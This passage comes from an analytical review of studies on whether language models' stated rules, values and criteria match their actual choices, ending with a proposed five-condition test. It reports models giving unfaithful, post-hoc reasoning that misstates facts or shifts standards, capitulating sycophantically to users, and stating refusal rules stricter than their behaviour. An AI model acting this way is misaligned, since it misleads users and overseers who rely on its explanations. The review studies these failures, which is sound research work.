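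The third stage uses only code. It works out whether each rule predicts refusal or compliance for each request, and leaves out requests for which the rule makes no prediction. The score for model $m$ on category $c$ is

$$\mathrm{SNCS}(m,c) = \frac{\text{requests on which prediction and behaviour agree}}{\text{requests for which the rule makes a prediction}}$$

A model's overall score is its average across categories, excluding those with opaque rules. The table shows the number of rules of each type, the overall score, and how often the model refused SORRY-Bench prompts.

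| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Score | Refused, original prompts | Refused, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

In most of the violations, a model had claimed it would always refuse a type of request, then complied with one. DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would always refuse requests for religious proselytising, but wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Llama-3.3-70B said it would supply copyrighted material only if the user had permission or a fair-use claim, then gave song lyrics to someone who mentioned neither. All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

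o4-mini had the highest score, but 29% of its rules were opaque. Mittal treats this as a failure to articulate a policy. It could equally be a trained reluctance to discuss one, since the model's reply about hate speech was a refusal and not a muddled description.

### What the audit's score measures

On SORRY-Bench prompts, absolute, conditional and adaptive rules all predict refusal, because the requests are harmful and don't meet the exceptions that models name. All 14,072 violations came from these prompts. A model that refused everything would therefore get a perfect score whatever rules it had stated, and o4-mini leads largely because it refuses most often. The audit hardly tested whether models help when the conditions of a conditional rule are met. An absolute rule should also have produced violations whenever a model answered a harmless prompt from XSTest, one of the other benchmarks.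 The models complied with 24% to 64% of XSTest prompts, but the audit records no violations there, so these prompts seem to have had little effect on the scores.

GPT-4.1's second place is partly an artefact of which prompts were scored. It violated its adaptive rules about 113 times across 32 categories, or 3.5 times per category. Its average score on those categories was 0.636, so 3.5 violations must be about 36% of the prompts scored. That implies roughly ten prompts per category, which is the number of original SORRY-Bench prompts in each. The same calculation gives about 200 prompts for each of its absolute and conditional categories, most of them altered versions that models refuse far less often. GPT-4.1's lead is much smaller on absolute rules alone, where it scored 0.324, compared with 0.264 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.214 for Llama-3.3-70B.

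Mittal chose DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge on the grounds that it was external to the four models under test, but it is one of the four, so it classified its own rules and some of its own replies. This probably had little effect on the comparison. GPT-4o, the second judge, agreed with 43 of DeepSeek-V3.1's 45 classifications of its own rules, and a wrong label mainly changes which prompts count, since every type of rule predicts refusal. The judges' disagreement about o4-mini is more serious. GPT-4o classified as opaque 13 of the 20 o4-mini rules that DeepSeek-V3.1 had classified as absolute. If GPT-4o is right, o4-mini stated no testable policy for about half the categories or more.

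The search for refusal phrases is a bigger problem, because the phrases are in English and the altered prompts include translations and encoded text. If a model declines a Chinese request in a few sentences of Chinese, the program finds none of its phrases and records compliance. It would also record compliance if a model failed to decode a message and gave a long reply. These errors may explain some of the drop in refusals on altered prompts, such as GPT-4.1's fall from 67% to 23%. The audit can also err in the other direction, by overcounting refusals. Mittal ran the models through Microsoft's Azure service, and when Azure's own content filter blocks a request, the audit counts the block as a refusal by the model.

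The original English prompts avoid the language problem, and the models still complied with 6% to 44% of them. But some requests don't closely match their category's title. The category for poisoning animals includes a request to list ten endangered fish and how to catch them, and the one for burglary includes a question about convincing a neighbour that part of his yard belongs to the user. A model that says it never helps with burglary hasn't clearly contradicted itself by answering the question about the yard. The audit shows that some confidently stated rules are false, as with the Facebook post, but its scores are a poor measure of how often this happens.

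A fairer test of self-knowledge is whether a model refuses more in categories where it claims an absolute rule than in those where it allows exceptions. DeepSeek-V3.1 did, with scores of 0.264 and 0.119. For the other three models, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Predicting the response to a single request

Models predict their refusals much better when asked about one request instead of a category. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed each model a request and asked whether it would refuse, then gave it the same request in a new conversation. The study used 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its response correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. On requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, accuracy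 fell to between 56% and 79%.

Much of this success may require no special self-knowledge. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, and two-thirds of the requests were in the lowest three. Models refused 0.3% of requests at level three and 57% at level four. If they never refused requests at the first two levels and always refused those at the fifth, someone could predict about 93% of the responses from the levels alone. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Counting only complete refusals, not partial ones, lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy to 56.8%.

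Llama's errors show a particular way for a self-description to be wrong. Gondil separated a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its general tendency to predict refusal, using a standard measure:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, $F$ is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly predicted refusal, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Llama's $d'$ was 3.29 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 3.25, although their accuracy differed by almost 16 points. Llama's predictions distinguished the requests it was more likely to refuse, but it also predicted refusal for many that it then answered. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 63 errors, 60 were also wrong predictions of refusal. The false absolute rules in the audit also overstate how much a model refuses.

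### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models, using 23 general questions and 124 specific scenarios. One general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The related scenarios put the model in control of a car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else.

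Gu and colleagues asked each general question in 11 wordings and took the share of answers favouring a principle $A$ as the model's stated preference. The share of scenario choices that fitted $A$ was its revealed preference, and the deviation was the gap between them:

$$D = \left|\Pr(A \mid \text{context}) - \Pr(A)\right|$$

If a model endorses paying people by contribution in 9 of 11 wordings but follows that principle in 5 of 10 scenarios, the deviation is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, was much higher for GPT-4.1. Gu and colleagues calculate both measures from the same pair of proportions, and the divergence grows faster when the stated share is near 0 or 1, so the higher value doesn't support their inference that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply.

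Many of these deviations don't break the stated rule. In its general answer, GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one person to save five but didn't address sacrificing two. In the scenarios, it swerved to hit one person but not to hit two. Another general question asks whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the scenario then has the model choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose differently when playing one person, without contradicting itself.

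GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when answering as Peter, but the richer one when answering as Kate, who had the same looks and salary as Peter. When asked why, it talked about compatibility and didn't mention gender, the only difference between the two scenarios. If an employee asked this model for its criteria, it would be unlikely to list gender.

Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions. Neutral answers matter a great deal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 models prioritise 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values in pairs, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the order is identical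 and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a value in every comparison, the correlation between the values it stated and the values it acted on in dilemmas was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the comparisons and the researchers ranked the values from its remaining answers. Apparently, many of the forced choices had reflected preferences the model barely had. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to rank. A measured gap between what a model says and does can therefore depend heavily on whether each half of the test forces it to choose.

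Mahajan and colleagues also included each model's own ranking in the instructions before the dilemmas, which is close to pre-commitment prompting. This didn't reliably help. A few small models followed their ranking somewhat more closely, but many, including all the Claude models, followed it less closely than before. Gu and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that a model tends to stay consistent with a stated preference that is in its context. They gave this as their reason for keeping the general questions and scenarios in separate sessions, but they did not measure it.

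Both could be right about their own materials. A yes-or-no answer about a principle translates directly into a choice in the next scenario, but a ranking of 16 values helps only if the model works out which values each action serves. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same technique improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. Similarly, judges in Uyar's tests in the previous section followed a changed answer key far better than a changed pair of weights. A foundation that wants a model to follow its own list should probably keep the list short.

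### Keeping to a moral framework

In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum asked whether models reason consistently within one school of moral philosophy. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a dying mother with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband. They then wrote three versions of each scenario for each of three schools: deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their results; and virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person acting. Three small models each answered all 36 prompts. Software agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers looked for contradictions between answers to the three versions.

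The models gave each answer in a separate conversation, without access to their earlier answers. They also never stated a framework or agreed to follow one. The prompts only hinted at a framework, for example by mentioning a duty to tell the truth. The study therefore measures how consistent moral judgements are when prompts are reworded, and provides little evidence about whether models follow principles they have stated.

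Nokhiz and colleagues emphasise a contradiction rate of up to 78%. This figure comes from the deontological versions of the dementia scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all scenarios, schools and models, their tables imply 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even that may be too high, because the versions differ in more than wording. In one, the question is whether it is right to lie to the mother in breach of a duty to be truthful. In another, it is whether telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. In Llama-3.1-8B's hedged answers, the morality of the choice depended on motives and consequences in the first case, and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. The logical analysis treated these answers as conflicting, but most readers would think they mean nearly the same thing.

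### Reporting hidden weights

The best evidence that models can describe their own decision rules comes from an experiment in which researchers installed the rules in the models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a flat. Every option had five attributes, which for a flat included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each decision-maker a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the decision-maker would choose the option with the higher weighted total.

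Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker. The training examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights. To check that the models had learned the rules, the researchers had them make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

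In separate conversations, each model then received a pair of options and reported how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without giving its choice. It couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices, because they weren't in the conversation, or from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. On the same questions, it was 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the rules.

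A further round of training improved the reports. Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, and the correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved reports of preferences that nobody had installed. For 100 new characters, the models relied on what they already assumed those people would want, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

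These correlations require less accuracy than they seem to. Suppose a model could report only whether each attribute counted for or against an option, not how much, and got the direction right 81% of the time. If the weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports would still correlate with them at about 0.54. Such a model could report that Macbeth likes high ceilings, but not whether he would give up floor area to get them, and close decisions depend on such trade-offs.

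Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection to find their weights. Learning to choose by a rule may also have taught them to describe themselves as following it. The distinction matters little to someone who wants an accurate description, unless later training changes the choices but not the description.

### Why the results differ

These studies use different standards for an accurate description. A correlation of 0.54 counts as a success in the weights experiment, although it leaves over 70% of the variance in the weights unexplained. In the audit, a single answered request contradicts a rule containing the word "always". A model like Llama 3.1 405B, which roughly identified the requests it was more likely to refuse but put the boundary in the wrong place, would do well by the first standard and badly by the second.

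The questions also differed in how closely they matched the later decision. The fine-tuned models saw two actual options and five named attributes, and Gondil's models saw the exact request they would later receive. In the audit, the models saw only a category title. A model given a title like "animal poisoning" probably thinks of the worst requests in that category, and a rule that fits those will be too strict for the rest. The audit's prompt also pressed the models for a definite rule, which Mittal acknowledges may have made their answers more absolute. Forced choices had a similar effect on the value rankings in *Mind the Gap*.

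Some of the models may have had no stable policy to describe. Fine-tuning gave GPT-4o one formula for each decision-maker, with 50 choices that followed it exactly. Ordinary safety training draws on many judgements about particular cases, which may not add up to a rule the model could state. Without an installed rule, the untrained reports were mediocre, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.46, and so were the stated reasons in Freedman and Toni's experiments. Deliberative alignment tries to supply such a rule by training models to recall a written safety policy before replying.

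All the models in these studies are older than those now in use. The most recent are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both in Gondil's experiment. The audit and the weights experiment used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may describe themselves better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4, and in *Mind the Gap* the more capable models had higher correlations when they could give neutral answers about their values. But the *Mind the Gap* result comes from 16 models and did not appear with the other two ways of asking.

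The foundation's employee can run the comparison on whichever model she uses by asking it for weights in one conversation, having it choose between many invented pairs of proposals in others, and estimating the weights behind those choices. If the model's stated weight for methods is 50% but its choices imply 20%, that criterion conflicts with how it tends to choose, so she knows to check it first for drift when she includes the list in the conversation again.

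## Why a final answer departs from the stated criteria

The foundation's model stated weights of 50/30/20 and then recommended Proposal A against its own rule, but the employee can't tell why from the transcript. The model may have chosen A before scoring any proposals. The set of proposals, or something she said, may have influenced the choice. Or the model may have focused on one detail and stopped applying the rule. These causes can produce almost identical text but need different remedies, so she needs observations that distinguish them.

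### An answer fixed before the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests for post-hoc rationalisation by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model for an answer. If the answer stops changing partway through, the rest of the reasoning probably didn't affect it.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the forced early answers usually matched the final ones from the start, well before a second model could predict the final answer from the reasoning text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the early answers were much less reliable and improved as the reasoning went on. How early a model settles on an answer therefore seems to depend on how hard the question is for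 it.

If a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, that is weak evidence that its explanation is misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stayed the same mostly where models' prior beliefs were strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more common where those beliefs were weak.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the early answer inside five small models. They recorded each model's internal activity at the last token before its reasoning began, on yes-or-no tasks such as judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. They then subtracted the average activity for questions that ended in "no" from the average for those that ended in "yes":

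$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{yes}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{no}}$$

The alignment between the model's activity on a new question and $\mathbf{w}$ predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 model-task combinations. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the AUC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

Cox and colleagues also added multiples of $\mathbf{w}$ to the activity while the models wrote their reasoning. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than adding equally large vectors in unrelated directions. The reasoning behind the reversed answers went wrong in two main ways. In confabulation, the model invented a premise to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In non-entailment, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. The grant recommendation looks like non-entailment because the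 marks favored B but the model chose A, which the employee discovered by adding them up. If the model had confabulated, it would have given false marks that supported its choice, and adding them up would not have revealed the error.

Text in the conversation can still override an answer that the model would otherwise have given. Deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when Cox and colleagues replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of every model's answers changed on one task, spotting anachronisms. Stated criteria might also override an answer, although they support a particular one much less directly than the planted reasoning did.

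### Standards that shift to suit the answer

Those experiments altered the models or their reasoning, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found post-hoc rationalisation under ordinary prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether X is north of Y and whether Y is north of X, and asked each question ten times in separate conversations.

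A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. And the correct answer to the question it did worse on had to go against that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (95% interval) | Of those, pairs with a switched argument |
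|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% (12.57–14.47) | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% (6.68–8.16) | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% (5.85–7.24) | 28.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% (3.92–5.09) | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% (2.76–3.74) | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% (1.76–2.60) | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% (1.70–2.49) | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% (1.47–2.23) | 7.9% |
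| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% (0.92–1.55) | 21.7% |

The rates for the other seven models and settings ranged from 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget to 0.49% for ChatGPT-4o. All these models are at least a generation old. Arcuschin and colleagues retested five models, this time letting them answer "N/A". The rate fell for four of them, though only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o-mini, and rose slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

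In a switched argument, the model changes how it reasons between the two questions. For instance, when asked whether Carson City is north of Cape May County, DeepSeek R1 mostly answered no because the county's northernmost point lies further north. When asked the reverse, it compared Carson City with the county's main latitude and again answered no. This closely resembles the shifting hiring criteria that Uhlmann and Cohen described.

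More often, the stated facts changed while the standard stayed the same. In the median model, about 45% of unfaithful pairs included a switched argument, and about 52% showed only inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for the same film. These shares are approximate because the model that assigned the labels agreed only moderately with other raters.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the inconsistent facts. Rewording a question may change what a model recalls, and its answer may then really follow from the recalled facts. As evidence against this, they could predict much of Llama 3.3's lean from its internal activity before it began reasoning. Their predictor explained about two-thirds of the variation between types of question, including types it hadn't been trained on.

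### How early is the commitment?

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a small study, suggests that a model's early leaning toward an answer can persist through a lot of reasoning. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is the only sensible answer, because the car has to be there. Across 210 responses under five system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. In each condition, 85% to 100% of sampled responses recommended walking, even when the model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens. The reasoning in one response included the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, but never settled where it was.

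Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, on 22 of the responses. When applied to the activity just before the recommendation, the oracle output "walk" for 15 of them (68%). It output "walk" on only 17% of unrelated prompts, so a general bias toward that word can't explain the result. It also wasn't just repeating nearby text, since it often output "walk" when the tokens it examined included "drive" and not "walk".

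The evidence is still thin because it comes from one question, one small model and one layer of that model, and the oracle was fragile. When Jo gave the oracle activity that included the recommendation to walk, its answers identified the recommendation in 11 of 16 cases when the question offered a choice between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when the question was open-ended. Its answers were also "walk" for five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving, so they didn't predict which recommendation the model would make. They are more consistent with a default lean towards walking, which reasoning occasionally overcame, than with a settled decision.

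Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) give a further reason for caution in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A model about to write an option's name must carry information about that name, whether or not it will choose the option. On an artificial reasoning task, just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong option, they could identify that option 96.6% of the time. They could identify the model's eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by guessing. For another model on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the next option mentioned.

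This objection matters less for Cox and colleagues, who took their reading before the reasoning began, when the model was not about to name an option. It also cannot explain five of Jo's six "drive" responses, because in those the oracle's output was "walk" just before the model recommended driving.

In all these experiments, the model could see the question and its possible answers before it reasoned. In the foundation's two-call setup, the model writes its criteria before it sees the proposals, so it can't have settled on A by then. It could still settle on A as soon as the proposals arrive in the second call, before it gives any marks. That wouldn't necessarily be drift, because the criteria are already in the conversation and may have shaped the preference.

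Withholding the proposals also doesn't remove a bias that isn't tied to any particular proposal. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues measured were tied to types of question, such as a tendency to answer no whenever asked if one place is south of another. A habit of picking the first proposal would similarly apply no matter which proposal came first.

To test for early fixing, the employee can show the model the criteria and proposals, ask for an immediate choice, and compare it with the choice the model makes after marking. If the model chooses A both times although the marks favour B, that points to early fixing. If it first chooses B and moves to A while marking, the cause lies somewhere in the reasoning.

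### Options that pull the choice

Adding a third candidate that nobody should pick can also change the choice between two others. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and the third candidate a decoy. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested for the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

Their prompt asked the model to act as a fair recruiter and stated that two qualifications were equally important. For a nursing job these were clinical decision-making and patient care:

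| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Candidate C, the decoy, is worse than A on both qualifications but better than B on patient care. Adding C made both models more likely to hire A. The same happened in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over every order of the candidates, so position doesn't explain the shift. Adding a warning about the decoy effect to the prompt didn't remove the shift either. With GPT-3.5, the decoy's gender also affected the size of the shift, although gender had no bearing on the qualifications.

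However, if years of experience count equally, this result is a poor example of a model breaking its criteria. A and B both total nine years, so hiring either one is consistent with the prompt, and the decoy influenced a choice that the criteria had left open. Another finding fits this reading. When the third candidate had one year of one qualification and eight of the other, all three totals were nine, and GPT-4 tended to choose the candidate with the most balanced experience, although nothing in the prompt favoured balance.

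The experiment didn't test whether a decoy could overturn a clear lead, such as B's 7.1 to 6.5 in the grant example. Its results also can't show how strongly current models respond to decoys.

The test is to remove the losing proposal and run the case again. If the model marks each proposal independently and applies fixed weights, removing a losing proposal can't change the winner. If the winner changes more often than it does in reruns with all the proposals included, the set of proposals is affecting either the marks or the choice. The employee can find out which by having the model mark each proposal in a separate conversation, so that the marks can't depend on the other proposals.

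### Pressure from the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured it in five models that reason about images, including GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were reading clocks, interpreting pathology slides, solving mathematics problems with figures, and answering questions designed to reveal ethnic stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with a message supporting a wrong answer.

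Models adopted the wrong answer most often when the user simply asserted it. They did so 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% when the user claimed authority and 39.8% when the user said that others agreed.

In a second version, the model answered first and received the message afterwards, with its own correct reasoning and answer still in the conversation. This is a form of commitment, though to an answer instead of to criteria, and it did not reliably keep models from adopting the user's answer. The average rate of adoption fell from 36.9% to 10.8% for Grok 4.2 and from 59.6% to 54.5% for Mistral Small 4, but it rose from 40.1% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 17.0% to 23.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed for GPT-5.4-Mini.

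Judge models labelled where each capitulation first appeared in the reasoning, choosing from five places: the reading of the image, the inferences from it, an expression of doubt, a reference to the user's belief, and the final answer. On the clock task, 86% to 100% of capitulations began with the reading of the image, as the model reported the hands in positions that suited the user's answer. On the stereotype questions, 64% to 100% began when the model referred to the user's belief and deferred to it. Islam and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory, and agreement on the labels was only fair to moderate.

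Capitulation rarely appeared only in the final answer, since at most 0.5% of each model's responses contained sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer. Anyone who reads the reasoning therefore has a good chance of seeing signs of capitulation, but a check that only recomputes the verdict from the marks may miss it. For example, if the employee remarks that A looks stronger and the model responds by finding more rigour in A's methods, the new marks will support A under the original weights.

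To test whether the altered reasoning caused the wrong answers, Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of message. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, left the user's message in place, and asked only for the final answer. In mathematics, 79.2% of the answers became correct again, compared with only 31.4% in pathology.

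A complete line of reasoning often states its conclusion, so some of the recovery may have come from copying that conclusion. Still, the pathology result shows that correct reasoning in the conversation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When a judgement rests on a quick overall reading, as it seems to in many pathology questions, the user's opinion may influence the answer more directly.

Sycophancy is the easiest cause to isolate. The employee can rerun the case without her remark, or change the remark to say that B looks stronger. If the recommendation changes to match whichever option she favors, it is sycophantic, whatever reasons the model gives.

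### Lost criteria and side details

The last possibility is that the model starts out applying its criteria and then departs from them. The closest evidence comes from work on fact-checking, which uses the term "reasoning drift" in a different sense. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model's backtracking from an accurate line of reasoning because it has misinterpreted varied information, and includes cases in which the model focuses on unimportant aspects of a claim.

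In one paper's example, a model checked a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure, and another gave the equivalent in US dollars. The model treated the two currencies as a disagreement and rated the claim "conflicting" when it was true. By the paper's analysis, this problem affects about 34% of the claims in QuanTemp, a collection of real-world claims involving numbers.

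Their definition compares the reasoning with a correct path and doesn't require the model to have stated any criteria. In pre-commitment prompting, reasoning drift is a departure from what the model's own criteria imply, whether or not those criteria are good. Suppose a model states that it will rate a claim "conflicting" whenever its sources print different figures. If it then rates the Kenyan claim "conflicting", it reaches a false verdict without drifting from its criteria. Rating the claim true would be correct, but would count as drift because it breaks the stated rule. The 34% figure therefore doesn't measure how often models break their own rules.

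Chungkham and colleagues reduced errors by having a model produce several lines of reasoning and training a second model to pick the best. This improved performance on QuanTemp by 18.8% over a single attempt. They trained the second model to recognise reasoning that ended in the fact-checkers' verdict, so the gain may come from avoiding many kinds of mistakes, not only backtracking.

The studies here don't show that this kind of drift gets worse as the reasoning gets longer and the criteria are further back in the text. Chungkham and colleagues report that the problem they describe can occur whatever the length of the reasoning. Islam and colleagues found no consistent link between length and sycophancy, and in Arcuschin and colleagues' data the correlation between length and unfaithfulness was 0.009. But none of these experiments asked a model to keep applying a list of criteria over a long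 text, so forgetting is still a possible cause.

The employee can test whether the model lost track of its criteria by repeating them immediately before the verdict. If the model now follows its rule, losing track of it was probably the cause. If the model keeps returning to one feature, such as an unusual sampling method in Proposal A, she can remove that feature from the text and see whether the recommendation changes. When the feature falls under one of the criteria, the marks may change for good reason too, so she should compare the new verdict with the new marks.

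### What candidate-blind criteria can remedy

Criteria written before the model sees the candidates work best against standards that shift to suit a candidate. If DeepSeek R1 had first stated how to compare a city's latitude with a county's, a reader could have noticed that it used two methods. But fixing the standard doesn't stop a model from misreporting the facts. If grant decisions resembled Arcuschin and colleagues' geography and film questions, the standard would stay the same in around half the failures, and the model would reach its preferred verdict by misreporting what the proposals contain. Catching that requires evidence for each mark, or a second scorer.

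Stated criteria help with decoys, weak options that shift the choice between the others, only if the criteria determine which option wins. A rule that two qualifications are equally important can leave candidates tied, and a tie-break chosen before anyone sees the candidates would resolve this. The criteria can't stop a weak third proposal from affecting the marks of the other two, so marking each proposal separately also helps.

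If the model writes its criteria before the user reveals a preference, social pressure to agree with that preference can't influence the criteria. It can still influence the marks, which the model assigns later in a second call. The user can protect the marks by keeping their opinion out of that call.

Stating the criteria first does little to correct a bias the model has in every case, including any motivated reasoning it learned in training. The model may even write the bias into its criteria, and its verdicts will then follow them perfectly. When the model compares two proposals, showing them in both orders will reveal a preference for whichever comes first, but a preference for confident prose is harder to detect.

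If models do lose track of criteria, the two-call arrangement could make the problem worse, because it puts two long proposals between the list of criteria and the verdict. The employee can paste the list in again after the proposals, and the model will still have written it before seeing either one.

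## Whether stating criteria first makes answers more consistent or more accurate

Even if the foundation's employee can catch drift and trace its cause, she might get equally good recommendations by just asking the model which proposal to fund. Testing whether stating criteria first gives better answers requires running both prompts on the same cases, which few studies do.

### A test with five conditions

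A controlled test would give one model the same cases under five conditions:

| Condition | What the model does | What a comparison with criteria first would show |
|---|---|---|
| No criteria | Gives a verdict straight away | Whether the method helps at all |
| Criteria first | Writes criteria, then sees the candidates and gives a verdict | |
| Criteria after | Gives a verdict, then writes criteria | Whether a match between criteria and verdict is a sign of influence |
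| Another model's criteria | Applies a list that a different model wrote | Whether it matters who wrote the list |
| Filler | Writes equally long text that contains no standards, then gives a verdict | Whether the content of the criteria matters or only the extra text |

The test needs a filler condition because a model does more computation when it writes more text before its answer. If writing a few paragraphs on the foundation's history raised accuracy as much as stating criteria did, the gain would not be due to the criteria themselves.

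The criteria-after condition can reuse the verdicts from the no-criteria condition, because the employee asks for criteria only after the model has given its verdict. Accuracy is therefore the same in both. The criteria-after condition is useful as a baseline for adherence. If verdicts match criteria written afterwards as often as criteria written beforehand, a match is weak evidence that the criteria influenced the verdict.

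A test of repeatability should have the model write new criteria for each run in half of its repeated runs on each case, and reuse a single list in the other half. If answers vary more in the first half, the extra variation comes from changes in the criteria.

To measure accuracy, the test needs many cases with trusted labels. Suppose that on a share $d$ of cases one condition gives the right verdict and the other the wrong one, and that the first is more accurate overall by $\delta$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases must be about

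$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If the two conditions differ on a quarter of cases and the true gain is 3 percentage points, detecting that gain would take about 2,200 cases. RubricBench has only 1,147.

### The contrasts that researchers have run

Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both compared judging without criteria to judging with criteria that the judge wrote itself, before seeing the candidate answers. Both found that self-written criteria help far less than human-written ones, but they disagreed about whether self-written criteria help at all. In Sun and colleagues' test, the effect varied irregularly across judges and subjects. The table gives the change in accuracy on RubricBench, in percentage points, when each judge wrote its own criteria first.

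| Subject | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +10.1 | +5.2 | +2.8 |
| Instruction following | 0.0 | +0.8 | +4.9 |
| Science and mathematics | +3.6 | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| Coding | +0.3 | −2.2 | −4.8 |
| Safety | −11.2 | +13.7 | −5.1 |
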